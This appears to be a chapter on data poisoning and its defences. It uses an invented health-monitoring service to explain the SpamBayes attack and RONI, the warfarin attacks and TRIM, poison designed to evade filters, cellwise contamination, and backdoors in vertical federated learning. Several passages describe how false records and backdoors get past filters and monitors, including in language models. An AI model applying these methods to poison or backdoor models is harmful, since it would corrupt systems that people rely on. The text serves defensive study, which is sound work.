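The scale used for each measurement affects which records the filter removes. Suppose that in the invented monitoring service, records labelled "useful" have an average heart rate of 95 and an average step count of 2,000. A new record has a heart rate of 125 and a step count of 1,200. In raw units, its distance from the centre is √(30² + 800²), or about 801, almost all of it from the steps. If heart rates typically vary by 10 and step counts by 800, the operator can divide each difference by the typical variation. The distance is then √(3² + 1²),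 or about 3.2, most of it from the heart rate.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) also describes a "slab" filter, which considers only differences along the line between the two class centres because these are the most relevant for telling the classes apart.

Shahid and colleagues' defence for activity data found false labels by comparing neighbouring records. Deep k-NN, a defence discussed in *SAGE*, flags a record if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours. A high training loss can also expose false labels, but a model that has learned the attacker's pattern will give the false records a low loss.

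### The SpamBayes attack and Reject on Negative Impact

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how to ruin a spam filter with correctly labeled emails. They attacked SpamBayes, a free program with more than 700,000 downloads. It scores each word by how often the word has appeared in spam and in legitimate email, then combines the scores of the words in a message that most strongly indicate either class. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. When the filter trains on these emails, it learns to treat the words as signs of spam and starts to filter out legitimate emails that contain them.

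Suppose "meeting" appears in 5 of 5,000 spam emails and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Without a correction for rare words, its spam score is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or 0.09. If 101 attack emails containing the word are added to the spam, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to 0.68.

Nelson and colleagues first filled their attack emails with an English dictionary of 98,568 words. A list of 90,000 common words from Usenet, an online discussion network, worked better because it included slang and misspellings. When emails with this list made up 1 per cent of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate emails. But the attack emails were so long that, at 2 per cent of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails together. A limit on length might have stopped them.

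A "focused" attack needs far fewer words because it blocks only one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker fills the spam with words likely to appear in that email. Cinà and colleagues describe a similar attack on a competitor's offers. When the researchers added 300 such spam emails to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30 per cent of each target's words was enough to change how SpamBayes classified 60 per cent of the targets.

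To defend the filter, they proposed Reject on Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests each new email before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 emails for training and 50 for testing from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails, and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Compare their errors on the 50 test emails.
4. Repeat this with five samples in total, and reject the new email if it causes too many extra errors on average.

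Every dictionary attack email reduced the number of correctly recognised legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught all the attack emails without flagging any ordinary spam. The test was small, with 120 ordinary spam emails and 15 repetitions of each of seven dictionary attacks.

RONI failed against the focused attack because the harm appears only when the target email arrives, and that email is not among the 50 test emails. RONI is also slow, since screening 10,000 emails takes 50,000 extra rounds of training. That is feasible for a word-counting filter trained on 20 emails, but not for a large neural network. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) adds that RONI can give misleading results when a dataset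 is small compared with its number of features.

### False warfarin doses and the TRIM defence

An attacker can also avoid RONI by spreading the damage over many records that each do little harm. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Matthew Jagielski and colleagues tested such attacks on regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. One dataset covered 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The models predicted each patient's weekly dose from personal details, genes and other medicines.

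The attacker copied some records at random and changed their doses to the opposite extreme. A program then repeatedly adjusted the false records' features and doses in whichever direction increased the model's error. When false records made up 20 per cent of the training data, the predicted dose changed by at least 93 per cent for three quarters of patients, at least 139 per cent for half, and at least 359 per cent for one in ten. The median dose before the attack was 30 milligrams a week, and an increase of 139 per cent would raise that to about 72. With 8 per cent false records, the median change was 75 per cent. The model was LASSO, a form of linear regression, and no patient received the doses it predicted.

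Standard methods for handling outliers did poorly because many of the false records resembled honest ones. On house-price data, the attack multiplied one model's average squared error by 60. RANSAC, which repeatedly fits a model to random subsets and looks for records that disagree with it, reduced the error to 4.7 times its original level. Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight, produced more than three times the error of the undefended model, and RONI produced an error 18 per cent higher than the undefended model's.

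The researchers' own defence, TRIM, looks for a set of records that a single model can fit well. If the operator expects n honest records among N, it works as follows:

1. Choose n records at random and fit a model to them.
2. Calculate that model's error on all N records.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest errors and fit a new model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops changing.

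In a simple example, a model predicts the same dose for everyone. The honest doses are 28, 30, 31 and 33, and the false one is 70. If TRIM starts with 30, 31, 33 and 70, the average is 41. The false dose is 29 away from this average and no honest dose is more than 13 away, so TRIM drops the 70 and replaces it with the 28. The new average is 30.5, and another round changes nothing.

In the experiments, TRIM kept the squared error within 1 per cent of its level without an attack. The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let α be the number of false records divided by the number of honest ones. For ordinary linear regression, the best solution to TRIM's problem has an average squared error on some group of (1 − α)n honest records of at most

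1/(1 − α)

times the error of a model trained on clean data. With one false record for every five honest ones, the factor is 1.25. However, the steps above do not always find the best solution, and the guarantee leaves out up to αn honest records. In this example, the model could still be badly wrong for a fifth of the honest patients.

TRIM also requires the operator to specify how many records are false. If the operator assumes 20 per cent of 1,000 records are false when none are, TRIM discards the records of the 200 patients whose doses the model predicts worst.

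### Poisoned records designed to pass the filters

Many early attacks were designed without accounting for filters. Paudice and colleagues found that attacks meant to do the most damage produced feature vectors very different from genuine ones, so a distance filter caught them. Giving ordinary records false labels did less damage to an unprotected model, but these records were much harder to detect, so this simpler attack could do more harm when a filter was in place.

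Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past five filters. One filter used each record's distance from the class centre, another its distance to its fifth nearest neighbour, and a third its training loss. The other two were the slab filter and one that flags records that depart from the main patterns in the features. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5 per cent of records in each class, and the attacker could add false records equal to 3 per cent of the clean data.

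In two of the three attacks, the attacker first chooses a "decoy", a bad model that they want the defender's training to produce. The decoy should make many mistakes on new data but still fit most of the honest training data, because otherwise a small set of false records could not lead training to it. A program then searches for records that push training towards the decoy and still pass the filters.

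The attacker also places the false records close together. If several records sit at almost the same spot, each has near neighbours, so the neighbour filter doesn't flag them. A cluster also influences the model more than a single odd record does, so the model fits it more closely and the cluster gets a low training loss. Koh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an attack using only two such spots, one in each class, can achieve anything that a more scattered attack could. The result covers two common kinds of linear classifier, including logistic regression.

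| Data | Clean training records | Error without attack | Error with 3% false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or legitimate | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |

About 124 false emails were enough to multiply the Enron model's error by eight, whichever of the five filters the defender used. The handwritten digits were much harder to attack, and earlier work had proved that the centre and slab filters protect that dataset against small attacks. Koh and colleagues suspect the text data were more vulnerable because they had more features and less clearly separated classes.

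The attacker in these experiments had the big advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test data and how the defender trained the model. When the defender used a different training method, most of the filters still failed, but the loss filter prevented much of the damage. The false emails were just lists of word counts, which a person might have recognised as nonsense. All the models were linear, so the results do not show how well the same attacks would work on neural networks.

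### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Newer filters use more information about each record, but attackers can still adapt to them. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that filters remain largely ineffective against clean-label attacks and well-hidden backdoors. It suggests also checking a model's answers against outside knowledge, such as a medical database.

According to *TraceGuard* (2026), attackers have repeatedly learned to suppress whatever feature a new filter looks for while keeping the harmful effect. The paper also argues that a filter should estimate how many records to remove from each dataset, because operators don't know the contamination rate in advance. TRIM requires the operator to supply that number.

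*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested a filter that flags records with an unusual influence on a model that summarises text. When 10 per cent of the data were poisoned, the filter found 90.4 per cent of the false records. This fell to 73.8 per cent when the attacker adapted by mixing records with high and low influence. A separate test of the trained models still identified every poisoned model, so the operator would have known that something was wrong.

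In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned training text for language models could survive all 11 data-level defences they tried. They recommend adding provenance checks and audits of the trained model.

When operators update a model regularly, attackers can adapt by changing their false records after each update. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) therefore studies robustness certificates that bound the damage such an attacker can do.

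*SAGE* is more encouraging for operators who have already found some of the poison. An expert first examines a small number of records and marks each as clean or poisoned. A neural network, trained on a separate collection of images, then measures how similar every other record is to the marked ones. The suspicion score of a record x is

Σ gⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, xⱼ)) / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, xⱼ)),

where both sums run over the marked records, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned record and 0 for a clean one, and sim measures similarity. A larger τ gives the most similar records more weight. If x has a similarity of 0.9 to a poisoned record and 0.5 to a clean one, and τ is 5, the score is 0.88.

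On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, *SAGE* found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test without a backdoor. It discarded less than 2 per cent of the data, and after filtering the attacks succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time. The filter needs far fewer verified records than most earlier methods, but someone must first find poisoned examples, which is hard when the changes are invisible.

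### Filters that learn from contaminated data

Most filters calculate what is normal from the same data they are supposed to clean. Suppose 100 honest heart-rate readings have an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 10, and the operator removes anything more than three standard deviations above the average. If an attacker adds one reading of 120, the limit becomes about 108 and the filter removes the false reading. If the attacker adds ten readings of 120 instead, the average rises to 79 and the standard deviation to 16, so the limit rises to about 127 and all ten pass.

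An operator can avoid this by using a trusted reference set, a small set of data known to be sound. But if a false record gets into it, the defence may fail completely. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences that rely on such sets. One filters records, while the others inspect a trained model, repair it or make training more robust.

| Defence and measure | False records in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with false records |
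|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poisoned images found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD: AUC for recognising poisoned models | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse: backdoor success after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU: backdoor success after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net: model accuracy | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

A single poisoned image made the frequency detector almost useless. MW-Net, which trains models on data with false labels, performed much better, even though a fifth of its reference set was false.

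This kind of contamination is likely if an operator picks the reference set at random. If 1 per cent of a large dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 records has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one poisoned record. If 0.1 per cent is poisoned, the chance is still almost 10 per cent.

People inspecting the set by hand recognise false labels fairly well. But *SAGE* reports that the 48 professional annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study missed more than 86 per cent of poisoned images that had slightly altered pixels and correct labels. Existing automatic methods were also unreliable, and several did worse than random selection against some attacks.

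To build a cleaner reference set, Zeng and colleagues developed a program that divides the records into two parts that are as different as possible, so that a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other. The program then takes the reference set from the part that appears clean. In their tests, the selected sets contained no poisoned records under a wide range of attacks. The method depends on poisoned records being statistically different from honest ones, and a future attacker could try to make them similar.

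### Why many features help the attacker

Adding features can make a model more accurate, but it also gives an attacker more places to hide small changes. Suppose a record has 10,000 independent features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of an honest record from the centre is about 10,000, give or take 141. If an attacker raises every feature by 0.1, the squared distance rises by only about 100, less than the normal variation between honest records, so a filter that measures only distance would miss the change. But if the model adds up all the features, their sum rises by 1,000, or ten times its standard deviation.

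Instead of deleting suspicious records, developers can limit how strongly each record affects training. Each record produces a gradient, an arrow that shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on that record. Ordinary training follows the average of these arrows, so one extreme record can have a very large effect. A clipped mean shortens any arrow above a set length before averaging. A geometric median replaces the average with the point that has the smallest total distance to all the arrowheads.

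Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proved that even these methods can fail when a model has many parameters. Let D be the number of parameters, H the number of honest records and P the number of poisoned ones. Under the conditions below, an attacker can choose any model as a target and make training stop there if it reaches that point, provided that

D ≥ 169H²/P², or equivalently P ≥ 13H/√D.

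The reason is that honest records vary in many directions. Only about 1/√D of the length of a typical honest record's vector points in any one useful direction, where D is the number of model parameters, and the rest mostly cancels out. An attacker can point all the poisoned records the same way, so each can outweigh roughly √D honest ones. According to the formula, an attacker needs 41 poisoned records for every 100 honest ones when the model has 1,024 parameters, but only one per 100 when it has 1.69 million.

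The proof covers linear and logistic regression with a clipped mean or geometric median. It assumes that the attacker can choose both features and labels freely, and that honest feature vectors are equally likely to point in every direction, which is rarely true of real data. The model must have at least 1,024 parameters, and the number of honest records, H, must be at least 6,272 · D · ln D, where D is the number of parameters. For the model with 1.69 million parameters, that is about 150 billion records.

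For smaller datasets, Hoang gives a version that also requires P to be at least 728√(H ln D). With a billion honest records and the same model, the attacker would need about 87 million poisoned ones, almost nine for every 100 honest ones. The theorem therefore does not show that a few false records could take over any large model, and it does not cover a service with only six features. In experiments on artificial data and two sets of images, Hoang also found that using fewer features can make a model safer under attack but less able to learn complex patterns.

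Filtering records by their features may not help. In linear regression, an attacker can draw feature vectors from the same distribution as honest ones and label each with the target model's prediction, so that only the relation between features and labels is false.

### Honest people who look like outliers

As with the search for fake accounts, a filter can remove more honest records than false ones when attacks are rare. If 50 of 10,000 records are false and the filter discards 500, at least 450 of the discarded records are honest.

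These losses can fall heavily on small groups. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 records come from patients with an irregular heartbeat, and 240 of these records are among the 500 the filter discards, because their readings are unusual. The model then has only 60 examples of the condition. Its overall accuracy may hardly change, because these patients make up 3 per cent of the data. If the operator filters the test data the same way, testing will not reveal the problem either.

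TRIM could similarly discard the records of warfarin patients whose genes make them need an unusually small dose, because a model that has not yet learned the effect of those genes will predict their doses badly. The model then cannot learn the effect from those records. In an online shop, customers with rare tastes can look like fake accounts for the same reason.

A trusted reference set can make this worse if it leaves some people out. If a clinic verifies the records of 100 patients, most of them young, healthy older patients may look suspicious by comparison. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without also rejecting honest records unlike those in the set. They also point out that an attacker could make a filter discard valuable honest records, though they did not test this.

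More aggressive filtering can harm a model more than the attack does. In the backdoor tests in *SAGE*, only one competing method reduced the attacks' success much further than the paper's own method, and it discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50 per cent.

An operator can reduce the harm by giving suspicious records less weight instead of deleting them, or by asking the clinic to confirm the most important ones. The operator can also compare the share of records removed from each patient group to see whether the filter affects some groups more than others. The operator could then set a looser threshold for patients with irregular heartbeats, but an attacker could exploit this threshold by making false records imitate that condition. If the operator knows which device or clinic supplied each record, testing records in groups by origin may give clearer evidence than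 judging each patient alone.

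## Several sources in one feature vector

An operator can easily trace a suspicious record if one person or device supplied all of it. In the hypothetical monitoring service, though, every record combines values from a wristband, an air sensor, a patient and a clinic laboratory. An attacker who controls one source can falsify part of a record and leave the rest correct. This makes the false part harder to spot, and an operator who deletes the record also loses the correct part.

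### Rows, columns and single values

What an attacker can falsify depends on which part of the data table the compromised source fills.

| Source | What it supplies | Part of the table |
|---|---|---|
| A patient without a wristband who enters everything on a web form | All values in that patient's records | Whole rows |
| The laboratory that does all the blood tests | Potassium in every record | One column |
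| The company that makes all the wristbands | Heart rate and step count in every record | Two columns |
| One patient's air sensor | Room temperature in that patient's records | Part of a column |
| Malicious software that occasionally alters readings on many phones | Single values of several kinds | Scattered values |

Most methods for handling contaminated data assume that a record is either wholly clean or wholly bad. Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues (2009), in *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data*, compared this assumption with cellwise contamination, in which each value can go wrong separately. Their model for feature j of a record is

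observed value = (1 − Bⱼ) · true value + Bⱼ · false value,

where Bⱼ is 1 if something has corrupted the value and 0 otherwise. If all the Bⱼ in a record are equal, the whole record is either clean or bad. If they are independent, a false heart rate says nothing about whether the potassium value in the same record is false. Real tables can contain both kinds of contamination as well as missing values, and Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, describe a model that combines all three.

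### How a few false values reach most records

Suppose each value is false with probability e, independently of the others. A single value is then sound with probability 1 − e, and all d values in a record are sound with probability (1 − e)ᵈ. The share of records with at least one false value is therefore

1 − (1 − e)ᵈ.

If 5 per cent of values are false, the share of records with at least one false value is 26 per cent for the service's six features, 54 per cent for 15 features and 64 per cent for 20. Robust methods that judge whole records need at least half of the records to be clean, so at this rate their guarantee no longer holds from 14 features onwards. If 1 per cent of values are false, it no longer holds from 69 features onwards.

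The formula is older than the published research on it. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2023), in *Challenges of cellwise outliers*, write that one of them heard it presented as an open problem in seminars at ETH Zürich in the early 1980s. In one of their examples, a survey of 39 car brands and seven attributes, a program flagged 19 of the 273 values as unusual, or 7 per cent. These values belonged to 15 brands, or 38 per cent, which is close to the 40 per cent the formula gives. The flagged values were unusual opinions, not errors, but they were spread over the table much as independent errors would be.

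Independence is a strong assumption, and the number of affected records changes a great deal without it. The next table shows four ways to place 10,000 false values, 5 per cent of the total, among 10,000 records with 20 features each.

| Position of the false values | Records affected |
|---|---|
| All the values of 500 records | 5% |
| Scattered at random | 64% |
| One in each record, spread evenly over the columns | 100% |
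| One entire column | 100% |

Faults that occur together affect fewer records than the formula suggests. If malicious software on 10 per cent of phones falsifies half of the values that pass through them, 5 per cent of all values are false but at most 10 per cent of records are affected. An attacker with access to many sources can instead spread the false values so that no record contains more than one. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw used this arrangement to prove a limit for methods that estimate the centre of a dataset and give the same answer however the axes are rotated. With d features, such a method can fail completely once about 1/d of the values in each column are false, which is 5 per cent for 20 features.

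Alqallaf and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. They generated 100 records with 15 features and shifted 15 per cent of the values by a constant, which affects 91 per cent of records on average. As they increased the constant, three robust estimates of the centre moved further from the true centre. The median of each column hardly moved, because most values in every column were unaltered. However, column medians ignore the relations between features.

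Su, Tarr and Muller (2023), in *Robust Variable Selection under Cellwise Contamination*, tested whether regression methods could find the five features that mattered among 20. When 2 per cent of values were false, affecting about a third of records, most of the robust methods found all five. At 5 per cent, two methods that assess whole records missed more of the five as the false values became more extreme. The researchers' own method, which uses each value's rank within its column, still found about 95 per cent of the relevant features when 10 per cent of values were false. The false values were random, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform against an attacker who chose them.

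Deleting every affected record would waste a lot of sound data. In the example with 10,000 records and randomly scattered errors, the operator would delete about 6,400 records, losing about 118,000 sound values to remove the 10,000 false ones. Tarr, Müller and Weber (2015) calculate in *Robust estimation of precision matrices under cellwise contamination* that with 30 features and 10 per cent false values, only 4 per cent of records would be left. An operator could instead delete or repair single values, but would first have to find the false ones.

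### When one sensor feeds every record

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) considers a sensor network in which each feature comes from a different sensor. An attacker who controls one sensor can change one value in every record. With 20 features, this contaminates 100 per cent of the records but only 5 per cent of the values. Robustness certificates that count manipulated records don't help against this attack, because they typically cover changes to less than 1 per cent of the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead train separate models on separate groups of features, so that one bad sensor can affect only one model.

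The formula 1 − (1 − e)ᵈ does not apply to this case, because the false values all fall in one column. Column medians also fail, because every value in that column is false.

Suppose the wristband maker's software lowers every heart rate by ten beats per minute. The column's average also falls by ten, so each reading stays the same distance from the average, and a filter that measures this distance doesn't detect the change. If patients need a call when their true heart rate exceeds 100, the model learns a limit of 90. Its alerts are correct as long as the wristbands keep reading ten beats too low, but if the maker later corrects the software, the model will also raise alerts for patients whose true heart rate is between 90 and 100.

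The maker could do subtler damage by lowering the reported heart rates only for some patients, such as those with very low step counts. The wristband measures both values, so its software can pick out these patients without information from the clinic.

### How sound features hide a false one

A record with one badly wrong value may still lie at an ordinary distance from the centre if it has many other features. Take d independent features that each follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance from the centre is

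x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d².

Each term has an average of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has an average of d and a variance of 2d. If an attacker shifts one feature by 4 standard deviations, its term becomes

(x + 4)² = x² + 8x + 16,

which is 16 larger on average. The attacker's 16 stays the same however many features there are, while the normal variation between honest records grows. The last column below shows how many of these false records a filter would catch if the operator set it to discard 1 per cent of honest ones.

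| Features | Average squared distance, honest records | Standard deviation | Added by the attack, in standard deviations | False records caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 73% |
| 20 | 20 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 41% |
| 100 | 100 | 14.1 | 1.1 | 12% |

The false value can still do as much harm as before. The distance weights all 100 features equally, but a trained model gives more weight to the useful ones. If heart rate is the best predictor of whether a patient needs a call, the model may depend on it heavily even though it is only one of the 100 features in the distance.

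Checking each feature separately avoids this dilution but can produce many false alarms. If honest values follow a normal distribution, about one in 16,000 is 4 or more standard deviations from the average. 10,000 records with 100 features each contain a million values, so about 63 honest ones would be that extreme by chance. Real measurements often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would add more false alarms. An attacker could also avoid detection by using a smaller shift that stays within the usual range.

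### Ordinary values in an unlikely combination

A false value need not be extreme. Hubert and colleagues give two examples from a dataset of 297 cars. One car, the Ssangyong Rodius, was listed as accelerating to 60 miles per hour in 0 seconds, an obvious error. The Fiat 500 Abarth was surprisingly narrow for a car with its top speed and acceleration, but a check of the width column alone would have missed this because its width was not unusual among all the cars. The width may well be correct, since a small sporty car is unusual but possible.

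The same can happen with the monitoring service. Suppose it adds each patient's pulse from the last clinic visit as a feature. Both the pulse and the wristband's heart rate average 75 with a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.8. A patient with 90 on the wristband and 60 at the clinic is 1.5 standard deviations from each average, which is quite ordinary. But the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of

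10 · √(2 − 2 · 0.8) = 6.3 beats,

so a difference of 30 is 4.7 standard deviations from zero. The two values clearly don't fit together.

The conflict doesn't show which value is false. The wristband may read too high, the clinic may have entered another patient's pulse, or the patient may have had a fever on the day of the alert, in which case both values are correct. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw call a conflict between two features undecidable on its own, but say that more features related to both can help. If a home blood-pressure monitor also shows a pulse of 88, the clinic's value looks less plausible as the patient's current pulse. That evidence is weak if the wristband and the monitor send their readings through the same hacked phone.

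The distance from the centre gives even less information about which source is at fault. A record with one feature 10 standard deviations from its average is as far from the centre as a record with four features 5 standard deviations away, because 10² equals 4 · 5². The first record may come from one failed source, while the second may come from four faulty sources, one faulty source that supplies all four values, or an honest patient who is very ill.

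Labels can conflict with features too. For example, a record might contain a heart rate of 140, the comment "I collapsed in the kitchen" and the label "not useful". A filter built to rely on the features will treat the label as false, while one built to rely on the label may discard the features. In the invented service, the same patient wrote the comment and chose the label, so the operator could at least ask the patient about the conflict. If a hospital supplied the label and would not share its records, the operator could not easily find out whether the label or the features were wrong.

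### How processing spreads a false value

The values in a training record have often gone through several calculations, and one false input can affect many of them. For example, if a wristband adds 14,000 false steps on one day, the seven-day average is 2,000 steps too high in seven daily records, and this smaller error is harder to notice.

Models that predict the next reading from earlier ones have a similar problem. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw simulated 1,000 readings that each depended on the previous three, and replaced every seventh with a false value. Most readings appear in four training records, once as the label and three times as a feature, so the 14 per cent of readings that were false appeared in 57 per cent of the records. The true weight of the latest reading was 0.5. Ordinary regression estimated it at 0.11, and a robust method that handles each record as a whole estimated it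 at 0.73. Two methods designed for single false values estimated it at 0.52 and 0.53.

A value that is rarely updated can also repeat an error across many records. The wristband measures a patient's heart rate all day, but the laboratory may test potassium only every three months. If the service raises 40 alerts for a patient between two tests, one false potassium result appears in 40 records. An operator who treated these as 40 separate measurements would think the value was well supported. Differences in timing can also make sources seem to conflict when they don't. For example, a normal potassium result from February doesn't contradict a complaint about muscle cramps in April. The operator also has to rescale values in different units before comparing them, as with the heart rates and step counts earlier.

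When a value is missing, operators often fill the gap with an estimate from the other features, which statisticians call imputation. Suppose a wristband reports no heart rate, and the service estimates one from the step count. If the step count is false, the estimated heart rate will be wrong too. But the two values will agree closely, so a check for contradictions would find nothing. Operators who mark estimated values can leave them out of such checks.

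Some methods replace the original columns with weighted sums of them, and a sum is false if any of its inputs is false. Alqallaf and colleagues give the example of two columns that each have 30 per cent false values, independently of each other. Both values are correct in only 49 per cent of records, so each new column has 51 per cent false values and its median no longer describes the honest data. With 15 columns and 15 per cent false values in each, more than 90 per cent of the sums would be false.

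Many systems turn a written comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model calculates from all the words in the comment. If the service turned "Dizzy since this morning" into 384 numbers, each record would have 389 features, of which 384 came from one sentence by the patient. A false comment could change all 384. The extra features would also make errors from other sources harder to detect. Even if the features were independent, a false heart rate 4 standard deviations too high would increase the squared distance by only 0.6 of its standard deviation. The numbers in an embedding are usually correlated, which makes the squared distance vary more and the false heart rate even harder to detect.

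### Poisoning by a partner that holds some of the features

Companies that hold different information about the same people can train a model together without sharing their raw data. This is called vertical federated learning, because each company holds different columns of the data. In the version of federated learning described earlier, each hospital or phone held complete records of different people.

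Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, use the example of an insurer that works with a wristband company and a health centre to predict applicants' risk. The insurer holds the labels. For each person in the training data, the process works as follows:

1. The wristband company and the health centre each run their own features through a local model and send the resulting embedding to the insurer.
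2. The insurer joins the embeddings, predicts the person's risk and compares the prediction with the label.
3. The insurer tells each partner how its embedding should change to reduce the error, and all three adjust their models.

The insurer never sees the heart rates or medical records, so it cannot check them. This lets a dishonest wristband company plant a backdoor that triggers the prediction "low risk". The company adds a hidden pattern to some of its embeddings during training, and later to the embedding of an applicant the insurer would otherwise reject.

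Zhao and colleagues tested nine published attacks of this kind under the same conditions. Several earlier studies had reported success rates above 80 per cent, but they used photographs that researchers had divided artificially between two parties. Zhao and colleagues added five datasets with more realistic divisions, three of which appear below. The success rate is how often the model assigned test cases with the hidden pattern to the attacker's chosen class, averaged over the true classes and the possible targets. An attack with no effect would still score about one divided by the number of classes, because the model assigns some cases to the chosen class anyway.

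| Data | Parties | Classes | Attack with no effect | Weakest attack | Median attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities from motion sensors | 2 | 18 | 6% | 0.04% | 8% | 72% |
| Heart recordings | 3 | 5 | 20% | 20% | 33% | 99% |
| Vehicle data | 2 | 3 | 33% | 33% | 90% | 96% |

Most attacks worked well on the vehicle data, but on the motion-sensor data the median attack was barely more effective than no attack. Some attacks also damaged the model so badly that the insurer would have noticed. The researchers measured ordinary performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and weighted every class equally. On the motion-sensor data, the least successful attack reduced this score from 63 per cent to 12 per cent, while the most successful one reduced it only to 61 per cent.

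The results could also depend on when training stopped. One attack's success rate on the vehicle data fell from 100 per cent to zero within two passes through the training data, and was back at 100 per cent two passes later.

Zhao and colleagues tried to detect attacks by comparing the largest number in each embedding with its usual range. This separated false embeddings from honest ones almost perfectly for attacks with high success rates, with an AUC close to 1, but the AUC was only about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. Two of the nine attacks limit their embeddings to make them look ordinary. One of them, BackSplitVFL, keeps the largest number within the maximum found in honest embeddings, but honest embeddings so rarely contain values that high that the false ones still stood out. A tighter limit might hide them better, but Zhao and colleagues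 leave open whether such an attack would still work.

The attackers also needed information about the labels, which the insurer holds. In most attacks, the attacker starts with at least one record known to belong to the target class and infers other labels from the embeddings or from the corrections the insurer sends back. On the vehicle data, making the attacker's labels 20 per cent less accurate could reduce one attack's success by more than 25 per cent. Zhao and colleagues argue that a partner may not know what the model predicts, and conclude that none of the nine attacks is practical.

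In *Is the Trigger Essential?*, by contrast, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) consider it realistic that a partner has a few labelled examples, because the parties usually share some before training and an attacker might buy others. This probably depends on the project. A wristband company helping an insurer assess risk could send in an application from one of its own employees and see what happens, but examples for all 18 classes of activity would be harder to obtain.

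Defences did not solve the problem either. On the motion-sensor data, the defence that most reduced the attacks' average success, from 20 to 6 per cent, also reduced the model's ordinary score from 63 to 0.3 per cent, which made the model useless. On the vehicle data, a defence called VFLMonitor reduced average success from 74 to 29 per cent. But the model's F1 score on the attacked cases fell from 36 to 32 per cent, so the defence often replaced the answer the attacker wanted with another wrong one. The defences designed for this setting also rely on embeddings known to be clean, which an insurer may not have.

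The insurer also cannot easily exclude a partner it suspects. Excluding the wristband company would remove several columns for every customer, and the model cannot make predictions without them. Zhao and colleagues note that the remaining parties would usually have to rebuild the whole system. A shop that bans a dishonest reviewer loses only some rows and can keep using its recommender.

A partner can also manipulate predictions without poisoning the training data. In the attack by Liu and colleagues, the partner follows the rules throughout training but keeps copies of its embeddings. Once the model is in use, the partner replaces an applicant's embedding with an exaggerated version of one typical of the desired class. In tests on five datasets, this succeeded 2 to 50 times as often as three earlier attacks, and it still worked with 32 partners. Screening the training data cannot prevent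 the attack, because all the training data are genuine.

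## Checking features against each other and limiting their influence

An operator can find out which of two conflicting values is false by predicting each one from related features and looking for the value that fits its prediction worst. Alternatively, the operator can leave the values alone and limit how much any one feature can affect the final prediction.

### Predicting each value from the others

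Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche (2016), in *Detecting Deviating Data Cells*, described a method called Detect Deviating Cells. It works as follows:

1. Put every column on the same scale by subtracting its typical value and dividing by its typical variation. Calculate both so that extreme values have little effect.
2. Temporarily set aside any value more than 2.576 units from zero. In clean, normally distributed data, this removes 1 per cent of values.
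3. Calculate the correlation between every two columns. Where it is at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, fit a line that predicts one column from the other.
4. Predict each value by averaging the predictions from the related columns, with more weight for stronger correlations. The value itself also counts, with a weight of 1.
5. Stretch the predictions, because averaging pulls them towards the middle.
6. Divide the gap between each value and its prediction by the typical gap in that column. If the result is more than 2.576 in either direction, flag the value and replace it with the prediction.
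7. Flag the whole record if its values differ too much from their predictions overall.
8. Convert everything back to the original units.

Suppose the monitoring service compares three measurements from just before an alert: the wristband's heart rate, the pulse from a home blood-pressure monitor, and the steps the patient's phone counted in the previous 15 minutes. Both heart rates average 75 with a standard deviation of 10, and the step count averages 300 with a standard deviation of 150. The correlation is 0.8 between the two heart rates and 0.6 between each of them and the step count.

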